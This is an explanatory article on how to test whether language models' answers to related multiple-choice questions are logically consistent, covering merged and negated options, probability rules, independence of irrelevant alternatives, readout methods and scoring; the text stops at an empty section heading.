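# Logical Consistency in Language Models' Answers to Related Multiple-Choice Questions

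## What it means for multiple-choice answers to fit together

A language model's answers to related multiple-choice questions are logically consistent when they can all be true together. Suppose a model is given a picture and answers that a guitar is to the upper left of a dog. If it then rejects "upper left or bottom right" when given coarser options, the two answers can't both be true. Researchers look for such contradictions by asking about the same facts in several forms and comparing the answers, which they can do without knowing where the guitar is.

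An *item* is one multiple-choice question and its options. An evaluator gives a language model the item as text, with each option on its own line after a letter, and tells the model to reply with a letter. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, began each four-option item with "Please select a correct option" and ended it by telling the model not to explain its answer. A program then either extracts the letter from the model's reply or ignores the reply and records the probability that the model assigns to each letter as its next word. The way an evaluator gets an answer or a probability from a model is the *readout*, and two readouts of the same model can disagree. *Decision models*, a class that became prominent in September 2026 when the company TypeSafe AI released Jev, return a probability for each option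 and don't write text.

A benchmark is a large collection of items with an *answer key*, the list of answers that count as correct. *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the usual setup for JEVal, its benchmark of 11,257 instances from 36 datasets. Each instance has a state *s* (the information needed for the decision), an instruction *i* (what to decide), criteria *c* (which answers are allowed) and one reference label *y\**. The model uses *s*, *i* and *c* to assign probabilities to the allowed answers, and its decision is the most probable answer. Accuracy is the percentage of decisions that equal *y\**.

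Each term in that percentage concerns one instance. If two instances concerned the same facts, a model could contradict itself between them, and the score would reflect a wrong answer but not the contradiction. In practice, this rarely arises. As Li, He and Li (2026) point out in *Beyond Calibration*, the benchmarks of Jev score each question in only one form, so there is no other version to compare it with.

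### One item asked in five ways

Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, gave d3-lite a question from RealWorldQA, a benchmark of questions about images. The model is the smallest in d3, an openly available family of decision models. The question is where the guitar is relative to the dog, and the options are "upper left" (the correct answer), "bottom right" and "center". These options are *exclusive* (at most one is correct) and *exhaustive* (at least one is).

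An evaluator can ask about the same picture in other forms by joining two options with "or" into a *merged option*, adding "not" to the question, asking a series of yes/no questions, or leaving out one option. Together the forms make a *question set*, a group of questions whose answers restrict one another. The table lists the right answer to each form for each place the guitar could be.

| Form | Guitar at upper left | Guitar at bottom right | Guitar at center |
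|---|---|---|---|
| Original item: "upper left", "bottom right", "center" | upper left | bottom right | center |
| Merged item: "upper left or bottom right", "center" | upper left or bottom right | upper left or bottom right | center |
| Negated question: "Is it true that the guitar is not to the upper left of the dog?" | no | yes | yes |
| Yes/no questions: "Is it at the upper left?", "Is it at the bottom right?", "Is it at the center?" | yes, no, no | no, yes, no | no, no, yes |
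| Shortened item: "upper left", "center" | upper left | neither option | center |

The negated form is a yes/no question because a multiple-choice version, such as "Which of these is *not* where the guitar is?", would have two right options out of three, and a model could give either without error.

Each column describes one way the picture could be, so two answers contradict each other when no column contains both. For example, d3-lite answered "upper left" on the original item and "center" on the merged item. These answers contradict each other because one appears only in the left-hand column and the other only in the right-hand column.

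The other contradictions follow from the table in the same way. "Upper left" on the original item contradicts "yes" to the negated question. "No" to the negated question contradicts "no" to "Is it at the upper left?", because the model has rejected both a statement and its denial. Among the three yes/no questions, two yeses violate exclusivity, and three noes rule out every position for the guitar. "Upper left" on the original item also contradicts "center" on the shortened one, because removing a wrong option cannot change which of the others is right.

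A model that answered "bottom right" on the original item cannot repeat that answer on the shortened item, where the option has been removed, so it has to pick another. An evaluator should exclude that pair rather than count it as a contradiction.

Some answers fit together even though they look odd. "Upper left or bottom right" on the merged item and "yes" to the negated question are both true if the guitar is at the bottom right. If the model also answers "no" to "Is it at the bottom right?", that answer is consistent with the merged answer (guitar at the upper left) and with the "yes" to the negated question (guitar at the center). Each pair of answers is therefore true for some position of the guitar, but no position makes all three true. An evaluator who compared answers only two at a time would miss this inconsistency.

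The same reasoning applies to probabilities, which are *coherent* when they all fit one probability distribution, here a distribution over the three positions. On the original item, d3-lite gave "upper left" a probability of 0.98, averaged over three orders of the options. The merged option is true whenever "upper left" is true, so it should have received at least 0.98. It received 0.31, which left 0.69 for "center", a position that had at most 0.02 on the original item. Probabilities can be incoherent even when the chosen answers fit together. If the merged option had received 0.60, the model would have picked it and the two choices would have fitted together, but 0.60 would still have been incoherent with 0.98.

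### Four things that go by the name of consistency

Much of the literature on "consistency" is not about whether a model's answers to related questions fit together logically. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no commonly agreed definition. Some researchers define the term to suit their own work, some use an overly broad definition, and others leave it undefined. For multiple-choice questions, four uses of the term need to be distinguished.

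Some authors use "consistency" to mean that a model gives the same answer when an evaluator repeats the identical call. The 2024 study of four-option items measures this as the share of calls that gave the most common answer, plus a small amount for any other answer that recurs. Five calls that return AAAAB score 0.8, and five that return BCDAB score 0.4. Among models from 2023, the study found that higher consistency in this sense did not indicate higher accuracy. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports that three identical calls to Jev, a decision model, returned differing values for 39.5% of items. When an evaluator compares two forms of a question, part of any mismatch may therefore come from variation between calls.

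Other authors use "consistency" to mean giving the same answer when the question is reworded or its options are reordered. *MM-SystemOneBias* (2026), a study of decision models that take images, defines it as the share of items on which the decision is the same in every presentation, with decisions matched by meaning rather than by letter. This is the simplest case of logical fit because the questions are equivalent, so the only relation to check is that the answers agree.

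Equivalence is not always easy to see, though. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built 350 families of five questions, in which the variants lightly rephrase a base question or restate it in a logically equivalent form. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but was consistent across the whole family in only 60.3% of families. Consistency was between 94% and 100% for light rephrasings but fell to 72.4% for the contrapositive, which turns "if A, then B" into "if not B, then not A".

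*Logical consistency* proper is logical fit between answers to questions that differ in content and may have different right answers. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from older models. Macaw, a question-answering model, answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?", but no to "Does a magpie have wings?". LLaMA-2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. Logical consistency can therefore require different answers, since the model's mistake was to give the same answer to both questions. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) extends the requirement to whole bundles of questions about one "case file", a set of shared premises, and tests whether all the answers in a bundle could be true at once.

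Finally, *self-consistency* is a method in which a program samples several worked solutions to one question from the model and keeps the most common final answer. Because each vote covers only one question, the method can make each answer more stable without making answers to different questions fit together. For example, majority votes on the original and the merged guitar item could still come out as "upper left" and "center". Cheng and colleagues note that some authors also use "self-consistency" to mean freedom from contradiction across questions. Readers therefore can't tell from the word alone which of the two a paper has measured.

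### Why a contradiction implies an error

Consistent answers can still be wrong. Suppose a model answers "center" on the original item, "center" on the merged item, "yes" to the negated question and "center" on the shortened item. These answers fit together, since they are all in the right-hand column of the table, but all four are wrong because the guitar is at the upper left. A model can also give coherent probabilities without using any information from the picture. If it gives each position one third and any merged pair two thirds, it satisfies every rule.

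In *Seeking in Space*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) let models move through photographs of real rooms and then answer several questions about each room. In one kitchen, the washing machine is 1.1 metres from the oven and 1.7 metres from a stool. Models estimate both distances and also say which object is closer to the washing machine. A model contradicts itself if its comparison disagrees with its own estimates. Claude Opus 5.5 never did so on the study's 84 linked sets of this type, yet its distance estimates across the benchmark earned only 54% of the available marks. This relation is easy to satisfy because two estimates can both be far off and still be in the right order. Opus did less well on a stricter relation. When the evaluators swapped the object a viewer stands at with the object the viewer faces, the correct answer became its mirror image, and Opus broke that relation in 15.1%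 of cases.

Right answers to questions about the same picture are always consistent, because they are all true of that picture. If a model's answers cannot all be true together, at least one of them must be wrong, and we can tell this without an answer key. Liu and colleagues describe inconsistency as a symptom of error, and they found no contradictions in any set of questions that a model had answered entirely correctly. A sound answer key guarantees this result, so it confirms that they built the linked questions properly but adds little about the models.

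When answers contradict each other, the table gives the minimum number of wrong answers but doesn't show which ones are wrong. That minimum is the smallest number of answers that differ from any one column. For d3-lite's "upper left" and "center", the counts for the three columns are one, two and one, so at least one answer is wrong. Only the answer key shows that the wrong answer is the one to the merged item.

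An answer key for one form of a question can help locate the error in an inconsistent set of answers. GPT-5.4-mini was wrong on 1.1% of Gu and Chen's base questions and inconsistent in 39.7% of the families, so in at least 38.6% of the families it answered the base question correctly and a reformulation incorrectly. A benchmark with only the base questions would have missed those errors.

All of this depends on the facts staying the same from one question to the next and on each question having exactly one right option. If "left" and "upper left" were both options, a model could choose "left" in one form of the question and "upper left" in another and be right both times, but the evaluator would wrongly record a contradiction.

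## Which relations between answers must hold

A few rules of probability account for every contradiction in the guitar example, and they apply to any item with exclusive and exhaustive options. P(A) is the probability that option A is right. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) start from non-negative probabilities and two rules. A sentence that must be true has probability 1. If two sentences can't both be true, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities. In the guitar example, the sentences that must be true include the item's assumption that the guitar is at exactly one of the three positions.

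A program acting on probabilities that break these rules can lose money whatever the facts are. Li and colleagues give this as a reason to test for coherence. Suppose a program treats d3-lite's probabilities as fair prices for tickets that pay $1 if a statement is true. It buys a ticket on "upper left" for $0.98 and sells one on "upper left or bottom right" for $0.31, a net cost of $0.67. If the guitar is at the upper left, the two payouts cancel. If it is at the bottom right, the program owes another $1, and if it is at the center, neither ticket pays. The program loses at least $0.67 in every case.

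### Deriving the relations

An item might have options A, B and C with probabilities 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. Reordering the options does not change what they state, so each must keep its probability.

When an evaluator merges A and B, the second rule gives P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) = 0.65. This relation is called *additivity*, and Noh and colleagues found that vision decision models regularly violate it. It also applies when an evaluator splits an option. If "upper left" and "lower left" replace "left", their probabilities must add up to the old one, but any division between them is consistent.

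Exactly one of "A" and "not A" is true, so P(not A) = 1 − P(A) = 0.60. Since exactly one option is right, "not A" is equivalent to "B or C", and "neither A nor B" is equivalent to C. Equivalent statements must have equal probabilities, so P(neither A nor B) = P(C) = 1 − P(A) − P(B) = 0.35. If an evaluator asks "Is it A?", "Is it B?" and "Is it C?" separately, each "yes" must have the same probability as the matching option, so the three must sum to 1.

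*Monotonicity* means that if X implies Y, then P(X) ≤ P(Y), because Y is true whenever X is and may also be true without X. d3-lite broke this rule with 0.98 and 0.31. The rule also links different items. A guitar to the upper left of the dog is also to the left of the dog, so "yes" to "Is the guitar to the left of the dog?" must be at least as probable as "upper left".

Dropping an option works differently because it changes what the model may take for granted. If C is false, the remaining probability is 0.65, and dividing by it makes the other two sum to 1 again:

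P(A given not C) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) = 0.40 / 0.65 ≈ 0.62

B gets the remaining 0.38. The odds of A against B (the ratio of their probabilities) are 8 to 5 both before and after C is removed.

Options joined with "and" matter mostly when they combine separate facts, since two exclusive options joined with "and" can never be true and must get 0. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to "the guitar is at the upper left" and 0.7 to "the dog is brown". Hutter and colleagues prove that for any two sentences

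P(X or Y) + P(X and Y) = P(X) + P(Y)

The right-hand side is 1.5, and P(X or Y) can't exceed 1, so "upper left and brown" must have a probability of at least 0.5. By monotonicity, it can have at most 0.7. "Neither at the upper left nor brown" must therefore have between 0 and 0.2. An evaluator can check these options only against a range, unless the model is also asked about one more combination. For example, if the model gives "upper left or brown" 0.9, then "upper left and brown" must get exactly 0.6.

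The same kind of constraint applies when a general rule links two statements. If a model assigns probability 0.9 to "a magpie is a bird" and 0.9 to "if a magpie is a bird, it has wings", the probability that both are true is at least 0.8. To be consistent, the model must therefore assign at least 0.8 to "a magpie has wings". In general, P(Y) ≥ P(X) + P(if X, then Y) − 1.

### Best guesses and assertions

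Many models return only a chosen option, so the relations that must hold between their answers depend on what the choice means. It may be a *best guess*, the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, or an *assertion*, a claim that the option is true. The guitar table treats answers as assertions. Under this reading, after any merge of options, the model must choose the option that contains its original answer. It must also answer "yes" to whatever that original answer implies and "no" to whatever it excludes.

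Consistency rules are weaker for best guesses than for assertions. Suppose a model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, so it picks C. If an evaluator merges A and B into one option, that option has probability 0.60 and the model must pick it. The answers "C" and "A or B" would be contradictory as assertions because they can't both be true, but each is the most probable option in its question under the same coherent distribution.

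With probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, the model picks A. The merged option "A or B" has 0.65, so the model must pick it after the merge. Whatever the numbers, if A beats every other option, then "A or B" beats every option that the evaluator did not merge. d3-lite therefore failed under both readings when it switched from "upper left" to "center".

If the evaluator also merges the winner's rivals, the option containing the winner no longer has to win. Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.40, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.25, so A wins the original item. After merging into "A or B" and "C or D", the totals are 0.45 and 0.55, so the model must pick "C or D". This can't happen if A has more than half of the probability, because any merged option that contains A also has more than half.

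Yes/no questions have the same asymmetry. If a model gives options A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, its best guess for each of "Is it A?", "Is it B?" and "Is it C?" is "no", although one of the options is right. Answering "yes" to two of these questions is never coherent, because each of the two options would need a probability above one half. The next table shows whether the common answer patterns are coherent, ignoring ties.

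| Answers | As assertions | As best guesses |
|---|---|---|
| "A", then "C" after merging A with B | contradictory | incoherent |
| "C", then "A or B" after merging A with B | contradictory | possible if P(C) is at most ½ |
| "A", then "C or D" after merging both pairs | contradictory | possible if P(A) is at most ½ |
| "A", then "no" to "Is it A?" | contradictory | possible if P(A) is at most ½ |
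| "no" to "Is it A?", "Is it B?" and "Is it C?" | contradictory | possible if no option exceeds ½ |
| "yes" to both "Is it A?" and "Is it B?" | contradictory | incoherent |
| "no" to both "Is it A?" and "Is it not A?" | contradictory | incoherent |
| "A", then "C" after dropping B | contradictory | incoherent |

Implication from two premises is also a weaker constraint when answers are read as best guesses. Macaw answered that a magpie is a bird, that birds have wings, and that a magpie has no wings. These answers contradict each other as assertions, but as best guesses they could be coherent if the model were unsure, since two premises with probability 0.6 each only require the conclusion to have a probability of at least 0.2. Implication from a single premise still holds for best guesses, because if X implies Y and X has a probability above one half, so does Y.

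Philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable person's best guesses may conflict in this way. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) discuss a student, Latif, who will attend Yale, Harvard, Stanford or NYU with probabilities of 38%, 30%, 20% and 12%. A person can sensibly guess "Yale" when asked where Latif will go, and also guess "no" when asked whether Latif will go to Yale, since "no" has a probability of 62%. Dorst and Mandelkern hold that a guess is always about a particular question, so these two guesses don't conflict. The standard for belief seems stricter. Holguín (2022) notes in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* that nearly everyone has held that it is rational to believe something only if the evidence for it is a good deal better than the evidence against it. By that standard, nobody given these probabilities should believe that Latif will go to Yale.

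Teague (2024), in *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry*, objects that the two guesses should agree because both are about whether Latif will go to Yale. People often settle a hard question by breaking it into yes/no questions, and Teague argues that this only makes sense if the answers to the parts constrain the answer to the whole. Someone who guessed "no" for each school and crossed it off would indeed have no school left. But this happens because they treat each guess as a settled fact, and the method still works if they carry forward the four probabilities instead.

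For language models, the appropriate reading depends on how people use the answers. If a benchmark scores each item separately, a model scores highest on average by giving its best guess on each one, even if the guesses contradict each other. In the example with 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, a model that answers "C" and then "A or B" gets exactly one of the two items right, whichever option is true. Repeating "C" gets 0.80 right on average, and answering "A" and then "A or B" gets 0.90. Requiring consistency can therefore lower accuracy. The stricter reading fits better if a program stores the answers as facts and combines them, or if the model has committed to an answer earlier in a conversation.

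An evaluator who sees only the chosen options should call a pattern of answers incoherent only if no probability distribution allows it. Counting every contradiction as a reasoning failure would penalize a model for being unsure.

### Conditions on the options and the wording

The probabilities of two options can be added to get the probability of "one or the other" only if the options are mutually exclusive. If a model gives 0.7 to "the guitar is on the left" and 0.5 to "the guitar is at the upper left", the probability of "left or upper left" must be 0.7, not 1.2, because the first statement already includes the second. When options overlap, the sum is only an upper limit.

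Answers to a choice question and to the corresponding yes/no questions need to match only if the options are also exhaustive. Suppose the guitar might be behind the dog, a position that the item doesn't list, and the model gives this a probability of 0.20. Its yes/no answers for the three listed positions could then be 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. In a choice question, the model must divide all the probability among the listed positions, which gives 0.50, 0.375 and 0.125. The two sets of answers differ but come from one coherent distribution. Li and colleagues report that Jev's developer also distinguishes between comparing the listed options in a choice question and judging a single statement in a yes/no question. In their own tests, Li and colleagues therefore included the same paragraph in every question, which defined the three possible labels and stated that exactly one applied. Negation doesn't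 need this precaution, because "A" and "not A" are exclusive and exhaustive whatever the other options are.

The reworded question must also keep its original meaning. "Is the guitar at the upper left or the bottom right?" can mean "Is it in either of these places?", which takes a yes or no, or "Which of these places is it in?". Speakers distinguish the two by intonation, which written text lacks. A negative question such as "Is the label not X?" can sound as if the speaker expects a particular answer. Li and colleagues avoided both problems by starting their questions with "Is it true that the label is…".

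A subtler condition is that the model must judge what is *true* rather than what is the *best* answer. Dorst and Mandelkern argue that a good guess balances the chance of being right against how informative it is. "Yale" is a natural guess with a 38% chance of being right, even though "Yale or Harvard" has a 68% chance. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" has a 70% chance but is a strange guess, because it leaves out a school more probable than two it includes. They use this to explain the *conjunction fallacy*, people's tendency to rank "X and Y" as more probable than X alone. On their account, people rate the statements as guesses and prefer the more informative one.

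An evaluator who merges options at random will often join the most probable option to an unlikely one and leave out one of intermediate probability. If the instruction is "choose the best answer", a model could rate the merged option lower than its probability warrants without misjudging any probability. The formulas fully apply only if the item asks which option is true, or how probable each one is.

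### Options that overlap or refer to the list

"All of the above" can't be true if the other options are mutually exclusive, so it must have probability 0. If it could be true, the other options can be true together, and the item can have more than one true answer. For example, if statements A, B and C are all true, then A is true even though the answer key marks it wrong. The probability of "all of the above" can't exceed that of the least probable statement. An evaluator can make the options exclusive by rewriting "A" as "only A" and adding options for the remaining combinations, or can ask about each statement separately. Shuffling the options also needs care, because moving "all of the above" up the list changes which options are above it.

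"None of the above" makes a list exhaustive, and its probability is 1 minus the total for the other options. Its meaning therefore depends on which other options are listed. Suppose A, B, C and "none of the above" have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and an evaluator removes B without saying that B is false. The removal merges B into "none of the above", whose probability rises to 0.40, while A and C stay at 0.40 and 0.20. An evaluator who expected the remaining options to keep the same probability ratios would wrongly record a violation.

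Nested options, such as "A" and "A or B", are both true whenever A is true. If A, B and C have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the options "A", "A or B" and "C" have probabilities of 0.40, 0.75 and 0.25, which sum to 1.40. A readout that forces the options to sum to 1 can't produce these numbers. A model that picks the most probable statement will never prefer "A" to "A or B", but one that favors informative answers may well do so. It is therefore better to put the two options in separate items and compare the results, or to ask a yes/no question about each.

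### When the odds between two options must stay fixed

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) is the rule that adding or removing a third option leaves the odds between two others unchanged. The derivation above includes an example, since dropping C left the odds of A against B at 8 to 5. But economists and psychologists have disputed the rule since the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed it for choices in the 1950s.

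Luce's version compares a long list with a shorter list taken from it. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020) state it in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*. The probability of choosing A from the long list equals the probability that the choice falls in the short list, times the probability of choosing A from the short list alone. If A, B and C have probabilities 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, the choice falls on A or B with probability 0.65. The probability of choosing A from A and B alone is then about 0.62, since 0.65 × 0.62 is about 0.40. In *A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice*, Yang and Brandenburger (2026) prove a general version of the result that choices satisfy IIA exactly when they obey this chain rule for conditional probabilities. In the version for single choices without probabilities, someone who picks A from the long list also picks A from any shorter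 list that still contains it.

Removing an option under IIA therefore changes the probabilities of the others in the same way as learning that the option is false. But a person who chooses from a shorter menu hasn't learned that anything is false, so IIA may not hold for their choices. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) consider three messages that guess someone's favorite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If people are evenly split between dogs and cats, "dog" and "cat" get one half each. Under IIA, adding "feline" as an equally appealing third message gives each message one third, so "dog" loses support because "cat" has a synonym. It would be more sensible for "dog" to keep one half and for the other two to get a quarter each, but that violates IIA because it changes the odds of "dog" against "cat" from 1:1 to 2:1.

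In questions of fact, near-duplicate options such as "cat" and "feline" are not mutually exclusive, because both can be true together. The total probability for the two synonyms must stay fixed, but nothing determines how a model should divide it between them. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* expresses the predictions of two theories as changes in log-odds when an exact copy of B is added to the options A and B. Under Luce's rule, the log-odds of A against B stay the same, while the log-odds of A against B and its copy together fall by ln 2. Under *elimination by aspects*, in which people narrow down the options by their features, the log-odds of A against B rise by ln 2, while those of A against B and its copy together stay the same. A coherent model must also keep the log-odds of A against the pair fixed, but it need not divide B's share equally. The study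 found that Jev's answers fit neither theory exactly.

IIA follows from probability theory when an evaluator drops an option that the model knows to be false, the remaining options are exclusive, and the removal was equally probable whichever remaining option is right. Statisticians call this last condition *coarsening at random*. *Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) uses the Monty Hall puzzle to show what happens when it fails. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. The player picks door 1, and the host, who never opens the player's door or reveals the car, opens door 3. The host had to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but could have opened either door 2 or door 3 if it is behind door 1. If the host chooses at random when free to do so, door 3 is twice as likely to be opened when the car is behind door 2 as when it is behind door 1, so the odds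 between doors 1 and 2 change from 1:1 to 1:2.

If an evaluator removes a wrong option at random, the relative odds of the remaining options should stay the same. The odds should change if the evaluator always keeps the model's first choice and removes a wrong option from the rest. Suppose a model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, and such an evaluator removes C. The probability of removing C was one half if A is right and one if B is right, so the odds of A against B become 0.20 to 0.25. A model that knew the procedure should now switch to B. In a separate call, the model sees only the shorter list and has no information about the removal, so keeping the old odds is the reasonable default. If the evaluator instead tells the model, after it answers in a conversation, that some other option is wrong, the evaluator should also state how they chose that option.

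Adding an option raises the same problem more often, because a list of options can itself be evidence. If the options for the year of an event are 1912 and 1950, adding 1913 suggests that the event happened in the 1910s, since people who write tests often place wrong answers close to the right one. A model may then shift its odds from 1950 towards 1912 without being incoherent. Noh and colleagues limited this risk by adding only options borrowed from unrelated items, treating them as wrong, and reporting the results separately. If the added option is a real possibility that the original list left out, the probabilities of the original options must all fall, but the odds between them stay the same as long as the new option gives no other information.

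The table below collects the relations. Unless a row gives other values, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35.

| Relation | Formula | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | P(A) is the same in every order | No option refers to its position | A keeps 0.40 |
| Merging | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) | A and B are exclusive | "A or B" gets 0.65 |
| Splitting | P(part 1) + P(part 2) = P(A) | The parts are exclusive and together cover A | "Upper left" and "lower left" share the probability of "left" |
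| Dropping | P(A given not C) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) | Exclusive and exhaustive options; C is false; the removal carries no other information | A rises to 0.62, B to 0.38 |
| Adding | P(A) / P(B) is unchanged | The new option excludes A and B and carries no other information | Adding D at 0.20 gives 0.32, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.20 |
| Negation | P(not A) = 1 − P(A) | Same facts, unambiguous wording | "Not A" gets 0.60 |
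| Yes/no per option | P(yes to "Is it A?") = P(A), and the yeses sum to 1 | Exclusive and exhaustive options, stated in every question | 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.35 = 1 |
| Neither/nor | P(neither A nor B) = 1 − P(A) − P(B) | A and B are exclusive | "Neither A nor B" gets 0.35 |
| "And" across separate facts | P(X) + P(Y) − 1 ≤ P(X and Y) ≤ the smaller of P(X) and P(Y) | The model judges truth, not the best answer | 0.8 and 0.7 allow 0.5 to 0.7 |
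| Monotonicity and implication | P(X) ≤ P(Y) | X implies Y; the model judges truth, not the best answer | "Upper left" can't exceed "left" |
| Implication through a rule | P(Y) ≥ P(X) + P(if X, then Y) − 1 | Same facts in all three questions | 0.9 and 0.9 require at least 0.8 |
| Removing B beside "none of the above" | New P(none) = old P(none) + P(B) | B may still be true; the options are exclusive | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 |

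## Reading out a model's answers and scoring a violation

To check any of these relations, an evaluator needs an answer or a probability from the model for each form of the question. Evaluators commonly use five readouts, and a consistency score always depends partly on which one they choose.

### Five readouts

The simplest readout is the letter the model writes. It works with any model that returns text, including one that reasons at length before answering, and other software often acts on it. But a program has to find the letter in the reply, and it can pick the wrong one. The program in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) takes the first character of the reply if it is a valid option letter, and otherwise searches for a letter standing alone. Under that rule, a reply that begins "Based on the picture" counts as B. The letter also carries no probability, so it can't be used to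 detect a violation that doesn't change the model's choice.

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token. An evaluator can therefore read the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" as the first token of the reply. One call gives the whole distribution, if the provider discloses it. The model also gives some probability to spaces, punctuation and opening words such as "The", so evaluators usually divide each letter's probability by the total for all the letters. When that total is small, the result reflects only a small part of the model's distribution. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, Li and colleagues found that the total for "yes" and "no" was below 0.8 on 29.8% of yes/no questions containing the word "or". Excluding the low totals reduced the average violation on these questions from 0.343 to 0.278. First-token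 probabilities also don't show what answer a model would reach after reasoning.

A third option is to ask the model to state its probabilities as numbers. This doesn't require access to token probabilities, but the numbers are coarse. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier research in which stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually on a multiple of five. In Li and colleagues' tests, 70.1% of the probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B stated were either 0.95 or 0.05. A model that used only these two values would either satisfy the negation rule exactly, by accepting one of "X" and "not X" and rejecting the other, or miss by 0.90, by accepting or rejecting both.

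An evaluator can also send the same question many times and count how often the model picks each option. This estimates the probabilities even for a closed model that reasons before answering, but a precise estimate takes many calls. With 100 calls, a share near one half has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

The count also depends on the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a program picks tokens. At temperature 1, the program draws each token with the probability the model gave it. At a lower temperature *T*, it first raises the probabilities to the power 1/*T* and rescales them, which favors the most probable token. Suppose a coherent model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35 and answers with a single letter. At a temperature of 0.5, it picks A or B in 64% of calls on the original item, but it picks "A or B" in 78% of calls on the merged item. The evaluator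 would record a violation of 13 percentage points that comes entirely from the temperature.

How often a model gives an answer can also differ from well-known probabilities. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) had GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat flip a coin and roll a die, and both models gave "heads" and "4" in every sample.

The last readout is a decision model's own output. A d3 model computes one score per listed option from its internal representation of the question, and *softmax* turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. There is no letter to extract, and no probability goes to irrelevant tokens. Because softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1 within each item, that sum is not evidence that they are consistent across items. Jev returns two decimals, so a comparison of A, B and "A or B" can be off by up to 0.015 from rounding alone.

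### Why readouts disagree

*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compared the ratings that models wrote with the ratings to which they gave the highest probability. Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable rating for 95–99% of items, but OLMo did so for as few as 58%. Part of the mismatch arises because models write numbers token by token. Suppose a model that writes one digit at a time gives "50" a probability of 0.35 and "70", "72" and "75" a probability of 0.20 each. The most probable number is 50, but the most probable first digit is 7, so always choosing the most probable token produces a number in the seventies.

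Even the direction of an error can depend on the readout. The probabilities of "X" and "not X" should sum to 1, but Li and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities summed to 0.74 on average, while the probabilities it stated summed to 1.05.

Researchers have not settled which readout is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists different studies that favor stated confidence, token probabilities or agreement among samples, and shows that the ranking of readouts can change with the method of comparison even when the answers stay the same. An evaluator should therefore use the same readout for every form of a question. If the original item had a first-token readout and the merged item a stated one, the evaluator could not tell whether a difference came from the readouts or the answers.

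### Scoring a question set

If an evaluator has only the options a model chose, the basic score is the *contradiction rate*, the share of question sets in which the choices can't all be true together. Evaluators who report this rate should state whether they count every contradiction between assertions or only the patterns of choices that no probability distribution allows.

Probabilities give more detail. Suppose a model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the original item, but gives "A or B" 0.5 and C 0.5 on the merged item.

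The *additivity error* is the merged option's probability minus the sum of its members' probabilities:

0.5 − (0.6 + 0.3) = −0.4

The minus sign means that the merged option got too little. Noh and colleagues use this score together with the *partition violation*, which covers all the options of the regrouped question. For each option, the evaluator takes the absolute difference between its probability and the sum it should have received, then adds up the differences and halves the total:

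½ × (|0.5 − 0.9| + |0.5 − 0.1|) = 0.4

The result is the amount of probability that would have to move, here from C to "A or B", to make the two answers agree. The partition violation always equals the size of the additivity error when the regrouped question has only two options, but the two can differ when it has more. For example, if a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and then gives "A or B" 0.6, C 0.35 and D 0.05, the additivity error is zero but the partition violation is 0.15. Positive and negative additivity errors also cancel when averaged, so the average shows the direction of a bias but not the typical size of the violations.

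In the first example, the merged option's probability is also 0.1 lower than that of A, its most likely member. Noh and colleagues count the merged options whose probability is at least 0.05 lower than that of their most likely member. This count is valid even if the options overlap.

In this example, the contradiction rate is sensitive to small changes in probability. The model chose A on the original item, and the merged item is a tie. If "A or B" had received 0.51, the choices would be consistent, and at 0.49 they would contradict each other, although the partition violation would barely change (0.39 and 0.41).

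For negation, the usual score is the *mean absolute negation error*, the average of |P(X) + P(not X) − 1|. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 give an error of 0.3. Without the absolute value, the average shows whether the model leans towards "yes" or "no". Li and colleagues also report the *same-side rate*, the share of pairs in which both probabilities are above 0.5 or both are below it. For these pairs, software with a threshold of 0.5 would accept both the statement and its negation, or reject both. A pair on the same side can have a smaller error than a pair on opposite sides. For example, probabilities of 0.49 and 0.49 give an error of 0.02, while 0.95 and 0.45 give an error of 0.40.

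A *set-level score* is the share of question sets that a model passes. It means little without the pass condition, because some studies require only that the answers in a set be consistent with each other, while others require every answer to be right. The score also depends on the size of the sets. If a model answers 97% of questions correctly and its errors are independent, it gets every answer right in 89% of sets of four questions but only 61% of sets of sixteen.

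### Violations that come from noise

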